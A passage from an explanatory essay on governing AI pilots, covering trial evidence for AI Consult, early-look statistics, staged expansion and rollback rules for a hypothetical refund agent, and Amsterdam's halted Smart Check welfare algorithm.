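Individual successes can't settle the question either. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. The tool may well have made a great difference to that child, but a trial has to count such cases along with those where the tool distracted a clinician or gave poor advice.

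Whether AI Consult passes a value test therefore depends on the benefit Penda wanted. There is good evidence that it improves notes, but the trial didn't establish that it reduces treatment failures. Two independent academics hired by the trial's sponsor calculated that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as hospital admissions and deaths could take more than 100,000 patients. The organisations involved decided not to extend the trial.

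### Looking at the results early

Pilot teams usually watch their results as they arrive. This can mislead them even if every individual calculation is correct.

Suppose the refund agent makes no difference to how long staff spend on a case. The shop compares handling times with and without the agent, using a test that wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time. If it runs the test once, at the end, it has a 5% chance of a false positive. If it tests after each fifth of the data and stops at the first positive result, the chance rises to about 14%:

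| Number of equally spaced looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

Five tests on completely separate data would give about a 23% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95^5). The figure is lower here because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to be similar. But a manager who checks a dashboard every morning and proposes expansion on the first good day looks many more than five times.

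#### Stricter thresholds for early success

Clinical researchers deal with this by planning the number of looks in advance and demanding stronger evidence at the early ones. With five looks, two common methods keep the total chance of a false positive at 5%:

| Look | Same threshold each time (Pocock) | Strict early threshold (O'Brien–Fleming) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
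| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

The O'Brien–Fleming method allows a trial to end at the first look only if the result is overwhelming. The final significance threshold stays close to the usual 5%, so looking early makes a significant final result only slightly harder to reach. The method suits a pilot whose early results come from a few enthusiastic branches.

Improving the agent during the pilot creates a related problem. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) proposes rules for agents that modify their own instructions or tools. Lonkar argues that once developers have used a test result to alter an agent, they can't also use it to confirm that the altered agent works, so they need to test the new version on fresh cases. Lonkar has tested the proposal only in a statistical simulation, but the same reasoning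 applies when people make the changes.

#### Stopping early for harm

These strict thresholds apply to favorable results. The shop should check for serious harm every day and pause the agent if it finds any, because a false alarm costs a few days' savings, while a missed leak could hurt many customers. It should still write down what counts as an alarm. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes the agent could stop it over an ordinary bad day.

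In many clinical trials, an independent monitoring board watches for harm. In the AI Consult trial, investigators had to report serious events to the board within 48 hours of learning of them. The board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. Agweyu and colleagues set no rule for stopping the trial early if the results were encouraging.

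A shop could ask two people from outside the refund project, rather than a panel of doctors and statisticians, to review the interim results and keep the comparison from the project team until the pilot ends.

### Expanding in stages

Even if a proposal passes both tests, the system may behave differently at full volume. The company can limit any damage by expanding in steps, as Anthropic did with its browser agent and as Waymo's Safety Board can do by capping a release's mileage. Software engineers call a small first release a canary release.

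Expanding the refund agent would change both the number of cases it handles and how they are reviewed. If the shop made both changes at once and losses rose, it would struggle to find the cause. It could instead introduce flagged review and the $100 refund limit at the old volume, then increase the number of cases.

To stay within $300,000 a year at full volume, the shop can afford one bad refund of $100 for every 200 cases. From the pilot it expects about one in 375. Over four-week stages, that gives:

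| Stage | Cases a day | Expected bad refunds | Roll back above |
|---|---|---|---|
| New review method, old volume | 300 | 22 | 42 |
| First increase | 600 | 45 | 84 |
| Second increase | 1,000 | 75 | 140 |
| Proposed volume | 1,644 | 123 | 230 |

The shop should move to the next stage only if the upper bound is within the limit, which in the first stage means 31 bad refunds or fewer. Staying below the rollback figure isn't enough, because a true rate exactly at the limit would still produce 42 or fewer bad refunds about half the time. With 32 to 42, the shop should stay at 300 cases a day and collect more evidence. All these figures assume that auditors find every bad refund, which is more realistic at 300 cases a day than at 1,644.

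The stages limit the cost of a mistake. If the new controls stopped nothing, the first stage would lose about $8,400, compared with $46,000 for four weeks at full volume. Each stage also has to last long enough to reveal problems. If leaks take ten days to surface, a one-week stage with no reported leaks is almost worthless as evidence.

Rollback conditions should specify the trigger, who acts on it and what the shop returns to. The shop might use three:

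- One confirmed leak of bank details: the duty manager switches the agent off at once.
- Too many bad refunds: the operations manager returns to the previous stage within a day.
- A review backlog of more than one day: the operations manager reduces the volume until reviewers catch up.

As Lonkar points out, rolling back to an earlier configuration doesn't reverse what the agent has already done in the outside world. The shop can reinstate last month's software in minutes, but the money it sent to a fraudster is gone and a stranger may have read the customer's email. For actions like these, the company needs a control that works before they take effect. Holding each refund overnight, for example, would make honest customers wait a day longer, but it would let the shop cancel a whole day's payments if someone noticed a fault that evening.

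### A stop: Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam investigates some people who apply for welfare. Investigators can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes without notice. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to replace the caseworker who decides which applications to investigate. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more real errors and save €2.4 million a year.

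The designers took unusual care. Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. It used a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. The city consulted its data protection officer, outside experts and the consulting firm Deloitte. It also consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates. In March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

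#### Bias tests before the pilot

The city first ran the model on past applications and had investigators recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for two possible measures of fairness:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
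| Share of flagged applicants who had done nothing wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants on the first measure and to Dutch applicants on the second. The city chose the first because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

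The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do. They had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists gave some past cases more weight in training and others less. The gap between nationalities nearly disappeared. In internal tests the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city decided to try it on live applications.

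#### The live trial

The pilot ran in 2023, from April to July according to the city's *Researchworthiness* page in the Dutch Algorithm Register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and its flags now had consequences for the applicants.

The bias returned in the other direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports also found a bias against parents, which the city hadn't tested for. The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and those investigations were hardly more likely to find a problem than the ones caseworkers had chosen.

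The training data may explain the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of ordinary applicants. A model trained on such cases will tend to flag too many people. Lighthouse Reports thought the city could easily have fixed this by raising the score needed to flag an application, but found the reversed bias harder to explain.

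Chance may have contributed. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, a rate about 22% higher. If the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large would still appear about 15% of the time. A pilot of this size can therefore establish little about fairness between groups.

#### The city's reasons

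Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. His team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have struggled to justify a pilot that revealed "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

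The pilot had not shown that the model was fair, but it had not clearly shown that it was unfair either, and that alone would have been a reason to collect more evidence. But the model had also failed the test of value. It led to more investigations without finding problems much more often, so the people it wrongly flagged were burdened for almost no benefit to the city. That was a sound reason to end the live trial. Whether to end the whole project depended on whether a changed version had a realistic chance of success, and the team and the official disagreed about that.

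### Stopping because the benefit is too small

Many pilots end without scandal. Nebraska Medicine, a US health system, stopped testing an AI tool for its cancer registry, the database where a hospital records each cancer case. In *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026), the health system's chief transformation and digital officer explained that the tool's accuracy topped out near 80%.

Whether accuracy is still rising matters as much as its current level. If it is 80% and rising, an extension may be worthwhile. If it has stopped rising, another three months will probably produce the same result. Accuracy of 80% can also save very little time when nobody knows which records are wrong. Suppose a registrar needs 60 minutes to complete a record by hand, 45 minutes to check one from the tool and another 30 minutes to correct each faulty one. At 80% accuracy, the average is 51 minutes per record, a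 saving of only nine. If the tool could reliably mark the records it was likely to have got wrong, registrars could check only those and save far more time at the same accuracy.

*The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes other cases. FMOL Health in Louisiana cancelled a billing tool before launch because installing it was far more complex than the health system had been told. Baptist Health South Florida dropped an AI guide to its services that fewer than 100 patients a month were using. Neither organisation needed evidence that its tool was dangerous before stopping.

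### Pressures that distort the choice

#### Money already spent

Amsterdam estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte's work. It couldn't recover that money by continuing, so the amount should have had no bearing on whether to go on.

Suppose the shop needs another $100,000 to redesign a failed refund agent, which would then have a 10% chance of passing and be worth $500,000 if it did. The expected return is $50,000, less than the redesign would cost, so the shop should stop. This is true whether it has already spent $20,000 or $2 million, although the team will find stopping much harder to accept after spending $2 million. One remedy is to have someone who didn't approve the original spending make the decision.

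Fear of blame can instead push officials to stop a pilot. An official who continues a controversial pilot may be criticized for its every mistake, while few people will blame them for the mistakes of an older process. Groot Wassink openly mentioned the criticism he expected. That doesn't make his decision wrong, but a committee should distinguish harm to the public from embarrassment to itself.

#### A sponsor who judges the results

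The people who paid for a pilot or built the system often evaluate it too. OpenAI supplied the model behind AI Consult, funded the 2025 study, selected the doctors who rated the visits and took part in the analysis. The doctors didn't know which visits involved the tool, which is a strong safeguard against favouritism. The Gates Foundation funded the later trial, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis, though it gave Penda computing credits and technical advice. The two studies measured different outcomes, so the trial's less favourable result isn't evidence that sponsorship biased the first study. But the trial was more independent of OpenAI, so a buyer can put more trust in its findings about patients.

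Sponsors also tend to leave favourable claims in place. Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the algorithm as out of use but still includes the claim from before the pilot that the model could identify suspicious applications better than staff.

#### Pilots without an end date

A committee that dislikes every option can let the pilot keep running instead of choosing one. Customers then remain exposed to a system that nobody has approved for ordinary use, and staff come to depend on it. At 300 cases a day, the refund agent would handle 109,500 cases in a year under a pilot intended for 9,000.

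Every extension should therefore have a question to answer, an amount of evidence to collect, an end date and a default outcome. For the refund agent, the committee might write: "We will test 59 more seeded cases by 31 March. If the controls miss more than eight, or the test is incomplete, the agent returns to shadow mode." The default gives the team a reason to finish the test, because a team that expects a bad result could otherwise keep the pilot running by delaying it.

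### When waiting also causes harm

Extending a pilot is worth the cost only if the results could change the decision and a wrong decision would be expensive. In one of Srivastava's invented examples, an expansion would bring in $1.5 million if the controls are strong enough. He calculates that testing 59 seeded cases before deciding is worth about $365,000, far more than such a test would normally cost.

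Waiting can also harm patients when the existing practice leads to errors. If the error rates in the first AI Consult study held across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 of them. Each month of delay would leave about 1,800 visits with an avoidable error. The later trial makes it uncertain how many of those errors would have hurt anyone, so a committee should examine the claimed harm from delay as critically as the claimed safety of the system.

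A rough calculation can show how long an extension is worth. Suppose the shop's clerks wrongly refuse 40 honest customers a month. The committee thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent would reduce this to 25 and a 20% chance that it would raise it to 70. Expanding immediately prevents six wrongful refusals a month on average:

0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 30 = 6

Over a year, that is 72. If the shop first spent a month finding out which was true, it could expand only if the agent was better. That would prevent an average of 12 a month for the other 11 months, or 132. A six-month extension would prevent 72, the same as expanding at once, and a longer one would prevent fewer.

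The calculation assumes that the shop couldn't reverse an expansion. If it could expand, find out within a month whether that was a mistake, and roll back if necessary, it would prevent 138 wrongful refusals, slightly more than by waiting. Early expansion in stages is therefore attractive when the existing practice is bad and the new system's mistakes are easy to find and repair. It is much less attractive when the system could leak bank details, because the shop can't undo a leak.

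Amsterdam faced this problem when it stopped Smart Check and went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own tests had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that going back was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Their objections are a good reason not to treat the old process as harmless, but a weaker reason to continue the live trial, since the model was also biased and no better at finding errors.

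The city could have given the team its 12 months without exposing applicants to the model, by running it in shadow mode while caseworkers made the decisions. It could also have addressed the caseworkers' biases directly, with or without an algorithm. Amsterdam has promised a report on those biases but has postponed it several times.
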